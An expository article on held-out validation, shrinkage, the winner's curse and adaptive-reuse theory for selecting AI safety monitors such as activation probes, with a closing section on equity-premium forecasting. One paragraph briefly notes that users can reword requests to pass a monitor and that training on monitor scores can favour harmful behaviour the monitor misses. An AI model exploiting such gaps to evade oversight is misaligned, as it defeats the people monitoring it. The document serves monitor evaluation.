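# Out-of-Sample Validation for Choosing AI Safety Monitors

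## Held-out testing, shrinkage and the monitors being chosen

Out-of-sample validation means choosing among statistical models by their errors on data not used to fit them. Economists rely on it when they forecast a series such as unemployment with flexible models, which can fit almost any past data and still predict badly. AI developers use the same procedure to choose monitors, which are learned classifiers that flag harmful inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system. A monitor might flag a user's request for working malware, or an automated coding assistant's attempt to send private files to an outside server.

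Suppose a developer has twenty candidate monitors and one collection of conversations labelled harmful or harmless, and can deploy only one monitor. The simplest plan, fitting all twenty to the whole collection and keeping the one that makes the fewest mistakes on it, tends to pick the most flexible candidate. That candidate may not be the most accurate on new conversations.

### A perfect fit that predicts badly

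Five invented observations show the problem. The true relationship is y = x, but noise adds 0.5 to the first, third and fifth observations and subtracts 0.5 from the other two. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the analyst therefore records 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5.5. The best-fitting straight line misses each of these by 0.4 or 0.6. A fourth-degree polynomial passes through all five exactly, because it has five adjustable numbers. At a new point, x = 4.5, the true value is 4.5, the line gives 4.6 and the polynomial gives 3.7. At x = 6, just outside the observed range, the line gives 6.1 and the polynomial gives 21.5.

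This is overfitting. The polynomial matches the accidents of one dataset, here the alternating noise, and performs worse on new data. Monitors are at least as prone to it. A probe, one common kind of monitor, is a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of the model it monitors, which are the numbers that model computes at each layer as it processes text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, using a layer that produces 5,120 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe with one weight for each of those numbers, fitted to one activation vector from each of a thousand conversations, can generally reproduce any set of labels, even labels assigned by coin toss.

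Large networks do much the same in practice. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an experiment that replaces the true labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, with random ones. The network still reaches zero error on the training images, but its accuracy on new images drops to 10%, the rate expected from guessing. With the true labels, a network of about 1.6 million parameters also makes no errors on its 50,000 training images, and it classifies between 86% and 89% of new ones correctly. Because zero training error can accompany either good performance or guessing on new data, the developer has to measure performance on new data directly.

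### Training, validation and test sets

The usual remedy is to divide the labelled data in three. The developer fits each candidate's parameters on the training set, chooses among the fitted candidates on the validation set, and measures the chosen candidate only once, on the test set. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) explains why two parts are not enough. A train-and-test split gives a fair estimate of one model's error, but analysts also tune settings, and if they tune them on the test set, the estimate is no longer fair.

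Those settings are the hyperparameters. Parameters are the numbers that fitting adjusts, such as the slope of a line or the weights of a probe. Hyperparameters are choices the developer makes before fitting starts, such as how long to train or how strongly to penalise large weights. The architecture, also fixed in advance, is the form of the model, including its layers, its width and its way of combining tokens. Alfano and colleagues tried six architectures, and for each one three layers of Beam to read from, two smoothing windows, three learning rates, two learning-rate schedules and three settings of the loss function, which makes 648 configurations. The probe they put forward has 349,697 parameters, which they fitted on 52,387 conversations. They kept another 6,390 for validation and 6,282 for testing.

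Developers with less data often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, fit on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a cross-validated search for probes that detect insecure code, followed by a single evaluation on 152 separate samples.

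The winning monitor's validation score tends to overstate its long-run performance. If each of the twenty monitors catches 80% of harmful conversations in the long run and the validation set contains 100 such conversations, their observed rates will vary around 80% by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If their errors are also independent, the best of the twenty will score about 87% on average. A developer who picks that monitor will expect 87% but get 80%. Real candidates tend to miss the same cases because they were trained on the same data, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

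Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) give as one of their examples choosing a machine-learning model, where the observed performance of the best-scoring candidate is biased upwards. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) illustrates the same point with a cartoon about testing jelly beans of many colours for a link with acne. If no colour has any effect and the tests are independent, testing twenty colours still gives a 64% chance that at least one appears significant at the conventional 5% level.

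The ranking of the candidates can change too. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six probe architectures and carried forward the one that scored highest on their development data, used as a validation set. Another architecture scored slightly higher on the test data. Luck may not fully explain this, since two of the test datasets had no counterpart in the development data.

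A fresh test set removes the bias because nobody used it to make the choice. But if a developer dislikes the test result and goes back to pick another candidate, the test set has become a second validation set. Theorists have derived bounds on the error that such repeated use can introduce.

### Shrinkage

Besides comparing flexible models, a developer can make each of them less flexible. Shrinkage does this by adding a penalty to the quantity that fitting minimises:

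average loss on the training set + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

Here the loss measures how wrong each prediction is, the w's are the model's d weights, and λ (lambda) is a hyperparameter that sets how strongly large weights are penalized. When λ is zero, only the fit counts. If the model also has more weights than there are observations, infinitely many settings of the weights may fit perfectly, and as Hardt and Recht point out, the training error gives no basis for choosing among them. When λ is very large, every weight is close to zero, and the model gives nearly the same answer for every input.

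The polynomial from the earlier example shows the effect of a moderate penalty. We write it in powers of the distance from the middle point, x = 3, and leave the constant term unpenalised. Without a penalty, the coefficients on the squared and fourth-power terms are −1.33 and 0.33, both pure noise. With squared error as the loss and λ = 1, they shrink to −0.09 and 0.06. The prediction at x = 4.5 moves from 3.7 to 4.0 (the truth is 4.5), and the one at x = 6 falls from 21.5 to 12.8. With a very large λ, the curve flattens to 3.1, the average of the five observations, which is a worse prediction at x = 4.5 than the unpenalised one. The penalty also reduces the slope, which was already correct. Shrinkage accepts some bias in return for less variance, meaning less sensitivity to the accidents of the sample.

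Developers choose λ on held-out data, as they do other hyperparameters, because training error is always lowest at λ = 0. In the search for code-security probes, researchers tried three penalty strengths alongside different layers and ways of pooling the tokens. Cross-validation picked the same strength, C = 0.01, for all five models. If C means what it does in scikit-learn, the library used for that selection, this was the heaviest penalty tested, and a still heavier one might have done better.

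The effect of shrinkage varies a lot. In the image network that Hardt and Recht discuss, a penalty on squared weights raised test accuracy in one comparison and lowered it in another, each time by less than a third of a percentage point. Shrinkage probably matters more for a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred labelled examples.

### Prompted models, fine-tuned classifiers and probes

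The twenty candidates need not be variants of one design. The simplest monitor to set up is a prompted language model. The developer writes an instruction describing what counts as harmful, gives it to a general-purpose model along with the conversation, and turns the reply into a score. Alfano and colleagues asked three such models for a whole number from 0 to 100. McKenzie and colleagues instead gave the model two possible continuations of the prompt, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one low-stakes, and compared how probable the model made each. Neither method changes the model's parameters, but choosing the wording can still lead to overfitting. McKenzie and colleagues tried a variety of templates for each model, and picking the best of several templates can overfit just as picking the best of several monitors can.

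A fine-tuned classifier is a language model whose parameters have been adjusted by training on labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the model's last layer, which normally produces the next word, with one that produces a classification, and then trained the whole model.

A probe monitors a model without changing it. It passes activations the model has already computed through a small function, in the simplest case a weighted sum converted to a score between 0 and 1. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network's layers contain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this use to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016 and describes their later use in safety monitoring.

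Probes are attractive mainly because they need little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that theirs need about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with comparable performance. Fine-tuning only the last layer of the watched model is an option between a probe and a separate classifier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that this outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the size of the watched model, while linear probes roughly matched a classifier 2% of its size.

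Developers also combine these designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a first classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one instead of refusing them, which cut the computing overhead by a factor of 5.4. Combining designs adds hyperparameters, such as how readily the first stage escalates, so the developer has more settings to choose on the same validation set.

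### Thresholds and error rates

Most monitors produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. The table below uses invented counts for a monitor tested on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at the bottom of each score band.

| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Recall | False-positive rate |
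|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 15 | 250 | 95% | 30% |
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 5 | 700 | 100% | 100% |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags 60 + 20 of the 100 harmful conversations and 10 + 40 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both. Neither rate depends on how common harm is, but the share of alarms that are genuine does. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 2% of this monitor's alarms at the 0.5 threshold will be genuine.

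AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC for the table is about 0.93, counting a harmful and a harmless conversation in the same band as half a success.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the false-positive rates a developer can accept. Hardt and Recht draw two curves with equal area, one reaching 80% recall at a 10% false-positive rate and the other only 50%. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, against 55% for the best language-model monitor, although their probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91. On a set of short cybersecurity requests, the probe of Alfano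 and colleagues had the highest AUROC of any monitor they compared, yet all three prompted language models did better at false-positive rates below 10%. A developer who can tolerate few false positives should therefore compare monitors at the rate they can tolerate, because choosing by AUROC may lead them to the wrong one.

The threshold is also chosen on validation data. Alfano and colleagues set theirs to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and it flagged 5.44% of harmless test conversations, within one standard error of the target.

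### What has to stay the same

The agreement was that close largely because the test set was a random-looking slice of the same collection. The standard theory assumes that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is drawn separately from the same population. Hardt and Recht give the example of repeatedly picking a voter at random from the whole electorate.

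Conversations are often related. One user may try the same request ten ways, and if five attempts are in the training set and five in the test set, a monitor can do well by matching near-copies. To prevent this, Alfano and colleagues kept related conversations on the same side of the split. Their 6,282 test conversations form only 3,619 groups.

For data that arrive in order, the key assumption is stationarity, meaning that the process producing the data keeps the same statistical behaviour over time. This month's unemployment rate depends on last month's, so the observations are not independent, but under stationarity a model's past forecast errors can still be a guide to its future ones. For a monitor, stationarity would mean that next month's users send the same mix of requests, with similar wording, as those in the labelled data. If they do not, there is distribution shift, a difference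 between the population the monitor was chosen on and the one it is used on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

The AI system being watched is separate from the monitor the developer is choosing, and it normally stays fixed during the comparison. Alfano and colleagues, for example, passed every conversation through a frozen copy of Beam, including conversations that other models had produced. After deployment, the developer may replace the watched system with a newer version, which changes a probe's inputs even if the probe itself stays the same. The evidence on such replacements is fairly encouraging. In the study of linear probes, which covered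 four model families and two kinds of successor model, the probes kept a similar AUROC on the successors, although the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

The developer decides when to replace the watched system and can test the probe again beforehand, but users' behaviour is harder to plan for. Someone whose request sets off an alarm can reword it until it passes, and the harmful conversations that reach the monitor then differ from the labelled ones in ways that depend on which monitor the developer chose. The AI system may shift in a similar way if developers use the monitor's scores as feedback in training, since training can then favour harmful behaviour that the monitor misses. Alfano and colleagues leave open how their probe would perform against a model that deliberately tries to evade it. A larger validation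 set would not answer that question if all of its conversations date from before the monitor was in use.

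## Theory: what a held-out score guarantees after many comparisons

The winner's curse arises even if next month's conversations come from the same population as the held-out ones. How large it can get depends on whether the developer fixed all the candidates beforehand or used earlier scores to design later ones.

### Candidates fixed in advance

Take a single monitor that the developer finished before looking at the n held-out cases. It gets each case right or wrong, and the cases are i.i.d. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities, limits how likely the observed error rate is to be off by ε or more:

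P(|observed error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With k monitors, the next step is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that at least one of the k scores is off by ε or more is at most 2k exp(−2nε²). If the developer accepts a failure probability of δ, setting the two equal and solving for ε gives

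ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores are within ε of their true values, where ε is of order √(log k / n) for fixed δ.

With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the margin ε is 4.3 percentage points for one monitor, 6.4 for 100 monitors and 8.0 for 10,000. It grows slowly because the number of monitors, k, appears only inside a logarithm. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

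The same margin ε implies that the chosen monitor's true error is at most 2ε above that of the best candidate, the one with the lowest true error. The chosen monitor's true error is at most ε above its observed error. Its observed error is no higher than the best candidate's, because the developer picked the monitor with the lowest observed error. The best candidate's observed error is, in turn, at most ε above its true error.

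This guarantee holds however flexible the monitors are, provided that the developer did not use the held-out cases to build them and that new cases come from the same population. The formula gives a margin of 2.8 percentage points on the overall error rate for the 648 probe configurations that Alfano and colleagues compared on 6,390 validation conversations. The true margin is probably somewhat different, because some of those conversations may be related to one another.

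Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious because it allows for the noisiest possible case, an error rate of 50%. ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, has a validation set of 50,000 images. For this set, at a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula above covers about 550 models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, calculated the probabilities exactly for models that are 75.6% accurate and got 257,397 models.

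### The best of 100 identical monitors

The bound limits how wrong the scores can be, and a larger version of the earlier twenty-monitor example shows how wrong the winner's score will typically be. Suppose each of 100 monitors misses 10% of harmful prompts in the long run, and a developer tests them all on 1,000 harmful prompts. If the scores are independent, each observed miss rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution falls on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest observed miss rate should be about 10 − 2.51 × 0.95 = 7.6%. The developer appears to have avoided a quarter of the misses, but the selected monitor will still miss 10% of harmful prompts in the long run.

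With ten such monitors the best would score about 8.5%, and with 1,000 about 6.9%. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula for tied leaders. The winner's score is inflated by about c/√n on average, where c is the expected maximum, across candidates, of the noise on a single case, treated as normal. Here c is 2.51 × 0.3, or about 0.75. The formula also covers candidates with correlated errors, for which c is smaller.

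On a fresh test set of 1,000 harmful prompts, the winner's expected miss rate is 10% again. The new score still has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points, so it may be 9% or 11%, but it is as likely to be too high as too low.

Selection is still worthwhile when the candidates' true miss rates differ. Suppose these rates are spread around 10% with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the same as the noise. The best-scoring of 100 candidates will then have a measured miss rate of about 6.6% and a true miss rate of about 8.3%. Half of its apparent advantage is real, so the developer has a better monitor than one picked at random.

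### When earlier scores guide the next candidate

Developers seldom fix every candidate in advance. They see that one layer or one batch of training data improved the validation score, and they build the next monitor accordingly. That monitor now depends on the held-out cases, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly. Hardt and Recht describe a simple strategy that exploits this:

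1. Create k classifiers that label every case by coin toss.
2. Score them on the n held-out cases and keep those with an error rate below 50%.
3. Combine the ones that remain by majority vote.

The combined classifier is still guessing, so its true accuracy is 50%, but its held-out accuracy is higher. One coin-tosser's held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and those that score above 50% exceed it by about 0.4/√n on average. About k/2 classifiers have this small advantage. In a majority vote, their advantages add up in proportion to k, while the noise grows only in proportion to √k. As long as k is well below n, the majority's held-out accuracy exceeds 50% by about 0.23 × √(k/n).

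With 1,000 cases and 100 coin-tossers, the vote scores about 57% and the luckiest coin-tosser scores 54%. With 1,000 coin-tossers, the vote scores 71% and the luckiest scores 55%.

The union bound gives √(log k / n) for the k coin-tossers because they were fixed before any scoring. The final vote depended on the scores and could have been any of 2^k combinations, so the bound has to cover all of them. Replacing k with 2^k inside the logarithm gives √(k/n).

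Hardt and Recht use the same kind of counting to show that no strategy can make the error much larger. An error rate on n cases can take n + 1 values, and each value might lead the analyst to a different next monitor. After k rounds, the analyst could have reached any of at most (n + 1)^k monitors. A union bound over all of them limits the error to order √(k log(n + 1) / n), only slightly above the error from the coin-tossing strategy. With 100 rounds and 1,000 cases, the margin at 95% confidence is 59 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

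Developers combine whatever helped on the validation set, and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates how this can inflate a held-out score. The simulation used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations by vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst used the held-out data both to screen attributes and to score the result.

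### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can query the held-out set only through the algorithm, which has a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For error rates, it works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a monitor, and the algorithm computes its error on the training set and on the held-out set.
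2. The algorithm compares the gap between the two errors with T plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training error. The analyst learns only that the two errors are close.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out error plus random noise, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. The noise is large enough that replacing one held-out case would barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns very little about individual cases and can't fit a monitor to their peculiarities. In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of queries that exceed the threshold grows more slowly than n².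 In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout used T = 0.04 and prevented the overfitting, though its answers could be off by up to about four percentage points.

The formal guarantee needs much more data than the simulation used. For 100 queries, a tolerance of five points, a budget of ten and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues say they ran the simulation with settings below those needed for the proof.

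A probe flexible enough to make no errors on its training set will show a large gap nearly every time, so nearly every query will use up some of the budget. The theorem doesn't require the first estimate to come from the training set, and a second validation set might work better for such probes.

A simpler way to reveal less is to announce a score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. Hardt and Recht describe this as the Ladder algorithm. For a suitable margin, the error in the announced best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the analyst picks the k candidates. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that revise themselves and test each revision on the same benchmark. The agent learns only whether each revision passed, and the method, REUSE, divides the permitted error probability among all possible sequences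 of passes and failures.

### Why heavily used benchmarks held up

By the late 2010s, thousands of papers had reported scores on the same few image benchmarks, often after extensive tuning. Several groups checked whether the worst-case theory described what researchers actually did, in which case those scores would have meant little.

One group built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures, then rescored a large collection of published models on them. All of the models did worse. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports accuracy drops of 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, and attributes them largely to distribution shift. Hardt and Recht report that models with higher scores on the old test sets also scored higher on the new ones, and that on CIFAR-10 the better models lost less accuracy. Overfitting to the test set should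 have produced the opposite pattern, since researchers had had the most time to adapt the newer and better models to it.

Researchers recovered 50,000 digits that had been left out of the standard test set for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Mania and colleagues report that these researchers observed no overfitting.

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, provided a broader check. Throughout a competition, entrants see a public ranking based on one held-out set. A second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

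One explanation, proposed by Mania and colleagues, is that the models resemble each other. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. The figure would have been 62% if models with the same accuracies had made their mistakes independently. When two models agree this often, a test set that overestimates one model's accuracy will usually overestimate the other's, so testing the second adds less to the chance that at least one score is misleading. By accounting for this similarity in the union bound, they could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many ImageNet models. Similarity also remained high during large automated searches over hyperparameters and architectures on CIFAR-10.

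In the example of 100 monitors, two monitors that each miss 10% of prompts would agree on 82% of them if their misses were independent. If every pair agreed on 91%, the correlation between their misses would be 0.5. The best monitor's measured miss rate would then be about 8.3% instead of 7.6%, so the similarity would reduce the winner's inflation by less than a third.

Other factors probably contribute. Researchers tend to publish only models that clearly beat the previous best, which limits what they learn from the test set much as the Ladder algorithm does. Mania and colleagues also cite evidence that overfitting to a test set is harder when there are many classes.

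That last point is less reassuring for monitors, which usually have two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. Their validation sets are often smaller as well. An observed accuracy on 50,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, compared with 0.95 for the miss rates in the example. The replications also compared models that researchers had tuned to very different degrees. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set. Results on these benchmarks are good evidence that ordinary reuse does far less harm than the worst case, but they don't show that a few hundred harmful prompts are enough for hundreds of rounds of tuning.

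### Leaderboards and private variants

More recent evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test many variants there privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking.

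Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to measure the effect of luck alone. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference is unsurprising given margins of error of around 20 points, but a developer allowed to keep only the higher score would still have gained several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may be a real difference in quality. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but their figures are inconsistent. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

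Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation on 14 benchmarks where the results for each task are public. They drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on that sample, and measured how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. The correction is the average of this excess over thousands of samples, scaled down because each sample is smaller than the full benchmark.

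The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the largest was for a benchmark with 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, the correction was 0.9 points. The two leaders were tied at 79.2% in a February 2026 snapshot. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction.

Xu and colleagues also checked the method by choosing the winner on half the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before correction and 0.7 after. The correction therefore provides much of the benefit of a fresh test set without setting any tasks aside. It doesn't account for variants missing from the ranking or models tuned on the benchmark.

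Outsiders don't know how many hidden variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many it would take for a published lead to lose statistical significance. Of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support even if the developer had tried only one variant.

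The top-ranked model did have a significant lead over its comparator, but whether that lead remains significant after accounting for the hidden variants depends on how similar the variants were. With 27 variants, it would remain significant only if the scores of every pair had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 once Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates. In each published model family they examined on the same benchmarks, the lowest correlation between any two members was at most 0.79.

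That correlation is harder to measure than it looks, because it depends on how the test questions are weighted. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for the score that determines the ranking. That score gave equal weight to two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319, and the smaller one accounted for 91% of the score's variance. A developer who averages a monitor's results over several datasets with equal weights may have the same problem, and may choose the monitor that was luckiest on the smallest dataset.

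A developer choosing its own monitor knows how many candidates it tried, but someone reading a published result usually doesn't unless the developer reports the number.

### Testing whether the winner is better

A developer may also want to know whether the winner truly beats the monitor already in use. Economists have long had tests for this kind of question. Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard one for comparing two forecasts in 1995. For each held-out period, the economist calculates d, the difference between the two forecasts' losses (their squared errors, for instance), and divides its average by its standard error:

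DM = average of d / √(Ω / P)

P is the number of held-out periods. Ω is the long-run variance of d, which includes d's covariances with its own past and future values, because a forecast that does badly this month may well do badly next month. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

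When cases are independent, the covariances are zero and the test becomes a paired comparison. Suppose monitor A misses 80 of 1,000 harmful prompts and monitor B misses 100, including 60 that both miss. Then A alone misses 20 and B alone misses 40, so they differ on 60 prompts. Their miss rates differ by two percentage points, with a standard error of 0.77 points, which gives a test statistic of 2.6. An analyst who treated the results as two separate samples would get a standard error of 1.3 points and a statistic of 1.6, and might wrongly conclude that there was no clear difference.

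This test suits two candidates picked in advance, but it is unreliable for the winner of a large comparison. In the example with 100 identical monitors, suppose the monitor already in use also misses 10% of prompts. In an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, the best of the 100 would appear significantly better than the current monitor more than half the time.

Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, accounts for the whole search. The null hypothesis is that no candidate is truly better than the benchmark, and the test statistic is the largest average improvement among the candidates. To see how large an improvement luck alone could produce, the analyst resamples the held-out periods many times, in blocks so that neighbouring periods stay together. For each resample, the analyst subtracts every candidate's original average improvement from its resampled one and records the largest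 difference. If the original maximum is larger than 95% of these differences, it is significant at the 5% level.

Each resample includes all the candidates' results for the same periods, so the method automatically accounts for similarity between the candidates. With the 100 identical monitors, the winner would need a statistic of about 3 instead of the usual one-sided 1.64.

Candidates that are clearly worse than the benchmark can make White's Reality Check too cautious. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem by giving those candidates less influence and dividing each improvement by its standard error. Yang and Chen test the same kind of null hypothesis as White, but they have to assume a correlation because they can't resample results they never see. They point out that rejecting the null hypothesis shows that at least one variant is better than the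 comparator, but that variant may not be the one the developer published.

Fitting adds another source of error. An economist may want to know how accurate a model would be with the parameters it would have given unlimited data, but can only test the fitted ones. *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods* (Escanciano and Parra, 2024) gives two conditions under which the usual confidence interval, the held-out loss plus or minus two standard errors, remains valid for machine-learned forecasts.

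The first is that, at the ideal parameters, a small change in any parameter has no first-order effect on the expected evaluation loss. This holds when the economist fits and evaluates the model with the same loss, such as squared error, but generally fails when they fit with squared error and evaluate with absolute error.

The second condition is that the fitted parameters approach the ideal ones quickly enough as the training data grow. Escanciano and Parra mainly study the lasso, a form of shrinkage that penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many to exactly zero. The lasso meets this condition if only a few predictors matter and the predictors aren't nearly copies of one another.

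Their simulations show that the interval can fail badly when many predictors matter. With 6,000 observations and 6,000 possible predictors, of which five mattered, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value 90% of the time when the training and held-out sets were the same size. Coverage rose to 95% when the held-out set was a quarter of the size of the training set. When about 50 predictors mattered, coverage fell to 0.2% with equal sets and 37% with the smaller held-out set. A smaller held-out set helps because it leaves more data for fitting, and because the wider interval makes the remaining error in the parameters matter less.

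A developer deploying one fitted monitor needs neither condition, because the monitor's parameters no longer change and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. The conditions matter more when the developer is choosing an architecture to refit later on new data. The result of refitting will also vary with the random seed. The first condition will often fail in that case, because developers typically fit probes with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy but compare them by recall at a low false-positive rate.

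## The forecasting record in economics

Economists came to insist on held-out tests largely because stock market predictors kept fitting the past and then failing. Much of the research on these predictors is about forecasting the equity premium, the return on the stock market minus the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills. By the early 2000s researchers had proposed many predictors, including the dividend-price ratio, interest rates and inflation, but much of the supporting evidence came from regressions fitted and assessed on the same data.

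### Predictors that fit the past

In 2008 Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal re-examined these predictors in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*. At each date they fitted a regression to the data available so far, forecast the next period, and compared the result with a very simple rival, the average premium up to that date. The usual summary of such a comparison is the out-of-sample R²:

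out-of-sample R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of the historical average)

A positive out-of-sample R² means that the model beat the average. According to *Timing the market* (2019), Welch and Goyal found that many variables gave significant forecasts in sample, but the out-of-sample R² was generally below zero. They concluded that the models were unstable and would not have helped an investor who had only the information available at the time.

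In-sample comparisons hide this problem. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) reports that all the Welch and Goyal predictors fit better than the historical mean in sample. This is almost guaranteed, because a least-squares regression can match the mean on its training data by setting the slope to zero.

Goyal and co-authors repeated the exercise in 2023 with new predictors and methods, and most models again had a negative or barely positive out-of-sample R², according to *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023). Other researchers now use their dataset to test methods. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) reports that it contains 39 monthly predictors, ranging from investor sentiment to commodity prices, with some data going back to 1926.

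One exception comes from *Timing the market* itself, which reports a positive out-of-sample R² in every period it covers for a model based on extreme prices. Such results are hard to interpret without knowing how many other predictors people tried on the same well-known series. *Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) calls the debate over predictability "likely impossible to settle".

### The cost of holding data out

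In the mid-2000s, Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that in-sample tests find predictability more often than out-of-sample tests mainly because they have more power, meaning a better chance of detecting a relationship that exists. Out-of-sample tests have less power because they use only part of the data to fit the model and only the rest to judge it. Inoue and Kilian did not consider searching through many predictors a plausible explanation for the gap, since it can distort both kinds of test.

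The loss of power can be large when the signal is weak. Suppose a predictor truly explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns, and an economist has 600 months of data. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects the relationship about 53% of the time when run on all 600 months, and about 34% of the time when run on only the last 300.

Estimation error is a second problem. Estimating one slope from n months of data adds about 1/n of the variance of returns to the squared forecast error, so the expected out-of-sample R² is roughly 0.5% − 1/n. This is 0.17% with 300 months of data, zero with 200, and −0.33% with 120. With only 120 months, the economist may well reject a predictor that carries real information. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) studies the same gap between true and out-of-sample R² for models with up to 20,000 features, and derives a lower bound on true predictability.

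Welch and Goyal answered that investors can trade only on the slope estimated from the data so far, not on the true slope, so a model that loses to the historical average because of estimation error is still bad to trade on. They also found that most of the models had predicted poorly in sample over the previous thirty years, which a lack of power in held-out tests can't explain.

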